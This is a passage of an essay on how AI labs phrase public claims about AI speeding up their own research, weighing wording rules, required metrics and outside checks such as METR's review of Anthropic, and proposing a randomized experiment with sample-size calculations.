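The old title describes a possible future in the present tense. The new one gives the finding and its limitation, so an editor who copies it copies both. It would suit a post about the figure better than it suits the June post, which also discussed a possible pause.

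In the first sentence, "merged lines of code" replaces "ship code" because "ship" suggests finished products. The baseline is always 2024 because Anthropic gave two different baselines. The company also wrote of "the typical engineer", but "on average" stays because its chart shows total code divided by the number of people who contributed any in the past year. If nine engineers in ten merged as much as before and the tenth merged 71 times as much, the average would be eight times the old level, but the typical engineer's output wouldn't have changed.

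The biggest change is the comparison with progress. Anthropic had published its April estimate in a system card but didn't repeat it in the June post. With the estimate in the sentence, readers can compare the two numbers and no longer need the warning that lines of code are "almost certainly an overstatement". Anthropic also noted in a footnote that GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, received about a billion code contributions in 2025 and was on pace for about 14 billion in 2026. Code output was rising sharply even at companies that don't build AI, so a large rise at Anthropic is weak evidence that AI is building AI.

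The summary is in the third person so that a reporter can paste it without editing. It attributes the estimate to the company and mentions what people do, which did not fit in the first sentence. This line probably matters most, since an AI-written article like Techkoll's may repeat it almost word for word.

The rewrite is still imprecise, because "less than twice" could mean 1.1 times or 1.9 times. METR found the same fault in the August risk report. Anthropic could have fixed this by publishing a number with a range, but it hadn't published one, or the method behind its estimate.

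### Rules that other fields have tried

The best evidence on whether such rules work comes from medical journals. In 2008 the CONSORT group, which sets standards for reporting clinical trials, issued a checklist for abstracts. Its items include the result in each group, the size and precision of the effect, any harms and the source of funding. Sally Hopewell and colleagues (2012) checked 955 abstracts published in five leading journals before and after the checklist came out. Where editors actively enforced it, abstracts reported an average of 5.4 of nine items nearly two years later, about 53% more than expected from the earlier trend. Where editors didn't enforce it, Hopewell and colleagues found no such improvement.

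Readers don't necessarily understand a fuller abstract better, but Isabelle Boutron and colleagues (2014) found that rewriting an abstract to remove spin affects how readers judge a treatment. They gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials that had shown no significant benefit on their main outcome. Half read the original, which had spin, and half read a version without it. Readers of the originals rated the treatment about 0.7 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale. They were also more interested in reading the full paper, so a writer who removes spin may lose some readers.

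American accounting rules come closest to the advice about activity and progress. Companies often report "adjusted" profits that leave out certain costs. Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required them to also give the nearest standard figure and a reconciliation showing how to get from one to the other. In an experiment by Brooke Elliott (2006), emphasis on the adjusted figure swayed amateur investors, and a reconciliation beside it reduced the effect. But professional analysts relied on the adjusted figure more when it was reconciled, apparently because it then looked more trustworthy. A lab's reconciliation would start with the eightfold increase in code, then give the lab's estimates of how much faster its researchers work as a result and how much faster its models improve, so that readers could see which step they doubted.

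Britain's Science Media Centre, which helps journalists cover science, promotes labels for the top of a press release. They show whether the research has passed peer review, what type of study it was and whether it involved people, animals or cells. A label for the eightfold figure might read "Company data. Activity measure. No outside check." The idea is appealing and easy to adopt, but no published trial seems to have tested whether the labels change news coverage. The closest evidence, Adams and colleagues' trial of added statements about cause and effect, was inconclusive.

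Another IPCC practice worth borrowing is rating confidence separately from probability. The panel bases confidence on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Jack Clark's 60% forecast and a bookmaker's 60% are the same probability, but the bookmaker has far more evidence. The IPCC's experience also shows that a good experiment doesn't change a publisher's habits by itself. More than a decade after Budescu and colleagues' first study, the summaries of the panel's latest reports still explained most of their probability words in a footnote.

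### Objections

Cautious wording may understate a real danger. Anthropic's public risk report sounded cautious about speed, while METR thought the company's models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. A lab that limits every alarming claim to what it can prove will warn the public late, because proof is usually the last evidence to arrive. Readers also take "very likely" to mean closer to even odds than the writer intended, which weakens a warning further.

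The rules should therefore apply in both directions, so a title should also be no weaker than the finding. The main caveat is the one that would most change a reader's conclusion, and sometimes it makes the news more worrying. When Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of its code, for example, the caveat was that the true share might be higher. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, but the top of its range, three times, matters more for safety than the bottom. So does METR's finding, which Lorica reports, that no obvious bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. A cautious writer would include both, even though they make the account less reassuring.

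Journalists will simplify whatever a lab writes. METR gave a careful range, but Scripps News ran a summary line with no range. When they simplify, though, journalists often choose from the words the lab gives them. TechRadar ran Udinmwen's (2026) *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, an article on OpenAI's November figures, under at least three headlines. The main one pairs that strength with a weakness, adding that agents "stumble on core software engineering". A version for Apple News ends with a quotation, "humans are still central to AI development". The third sets the 46% of tasks that agents finish beside the $23,000 a day that top researchers spend on them. This is only one article, but it shows that a short, quotable sentence about what people do can get into a headline.

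McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions on the ground that disclosure may help rivals, while conceding that they made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. Some details, such as which training methods produced the gains, may do so, but labs can follow most of the advice without revealing them. A competitor learns nothing useful from a definition, or from the news that Claude graded its own work. The progress estimate is the difficult case, since rivals who learn that a lab is moving twice as fast may spend more to catch up. But Anthropic had already disclosed that it was moving less than twice as fast, and "roughly two" reveals little more.

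When a lab has to keep evidence secret, it can still admit that the evidence matters. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers then know how much they are taking on trust, which METR thought was "much more than would be ideal".

The most serious objection is that no company can be trusted to report on itself. A lab could follow all eight pieces of advice and still mislead people by publishing only the measures that suit it, and better wording can't prevent that.

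### Wording rules, required metrics and outside checks

Requiring every lab to publish the same metrics would make it harder for labs to pick flattering ones. Medical journals' experience suggests that someone has to enforce such a requirement, and that requests alone change little.

The rules would also have to specify what the labs count. Anthropic and OpenAI have both borrowed from Epoch AI's work on classifying AI research, which looks like the start of a common standard. But Anthropic counted tasks, while OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text that its agents produce. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of tokens. That is partly because planning takes few words. An agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence and then write ten thousand lines of code for its replacement, so counting tokens would make AI's role in decisions look tiny even if it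 were large.

Any required metric can also become uninformative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had already had this problem with Mythos Preview, which could handle tasks of at least 16 hours and was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. If a law required today's tests, labs would soon have to publish scores near 100%, from which readers would learn nothing. People may also start trying to raise a number once outsiders watch it. Anthropic doesn't reward its staff for lines of code, but a company whose regulator or shareholders followed that count every quarter would be tempted to do so.

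Outside checks address the problem of trust more directly, but they depend on access. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic gave it more access than it had expected. Still, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without asking to use the unreleased models. Anthropic plans to draw its embedded evaluators from several organisations, so readers wouldn't have to rely on one group's judgement. But Anthropic would still host them and could presumably end the arrangement. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers the full evidence without depending on the company's goodwill.

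Wording would matter even if verification were perfect. METR is independent and stated its range plainly, yet some people who read the news never saw it. The best way to make the figures reliable is an outside check on a short list of required metrics, and wording rules would do the most to help people understand them. If only one were possible, the outside check would be better, because a wrong number explained clearly is worse for readers than a correct one explained badly. But a lab can adopt the wording rules in an afternoon, so it has no reason to wait for the outside check.

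### An experiment on the labs' own texts

Nobody knows yet whether the rewritten version of the eightfold claim would leave readers better informed. Researchers could test this with an experiment modeled on Boutron and colleagues' study of abstracts. They would rewrite the introductions to several lab posts according to the advice, without changing the facts, and randomly give each participant the original or the rewritten version.

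The main outcome should be comprehension, because it has right answers. Participants could answer questions such as these:

- Who approves the work that Claude "leads"?
- Did the company report that its AI is improving eight times as fast?
- Has fully autonomous self-improvement already happened?

The researchers would measure readers' risk estimates, worry and policy support separately, and repeat the questions two weeks later. If readers of the rewritten texts answered no more accurately, labs should drop the advice.

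People's risk estimates are harder to interpret because nobody knows the correct one, so a text isn't better just because it makes people less afraid. Researchers could vary the facts as well as the wording. Participants would read about an invented company whose progress was either 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before, and the researchers would tell them afterwards that it was invented. Better wording should make people's risk estimates differ more between those two cases.

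The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²/d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The sum of the two, squared, is about 7.85. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, n is 2 × 7.85/0.01, or about 1,570 people per group and 3,140 in all. Since d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number.

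| People per group | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,570 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 393 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 150 | 0.32 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 8% |

Online panels can easily supply 3,140 members of the public. The version with an invented company needs about 12,560, because it compares two differences, and detecting a gap of 0.1 between them takes twice as many people in each of four groups. This is expensive but possible.

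Experts and legislative staff need separate samples, because a few hundred of them would barely affect the average of a large public sample. Neither group is likely to provide 3,140 people. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they invited. Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices, and a study of 3,140 people would need a participant from 43% of them.

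With 150 experts in each group, a study would probably miss a difference of 0.1, so a finding of "no significant effect" would be no reason to think that wording doesn't affect experts. A significant finding could also mislead. Only an observed difference of about 0.23 or more would count as significant, so if the true difference were 0.1, any significant result in the right direction would be more than twice the true size, even if the researchers made no mistakes.

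The study would need fewer people if each expert read one original and one rewritten text, on different subjects and in random order. If a person's two answers had a correlation of 0.5, it would need 785 people instead of 3,140, which is still a lot. Concentrating on comprehension is more practical because the effect may be much larger. If 40% of legislative staff who read the original knew who approves Claude's work, and 55% of those who read the rewritten version did, about 170 people per group would be enough. Studies of experts and staff should therefore treat comprehension as their main outcome and report any change in estimated risk with its full range.

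A lab could also run a simple version on its own website, much as van der Bles and colleagues did with a live BBC News page. The site would show each visitor one of two introductions at random, then ask one question about who approves the AI's work. Outside researchers should choose the question and hold the data, because otherwise the lab would again be evaluating itself.
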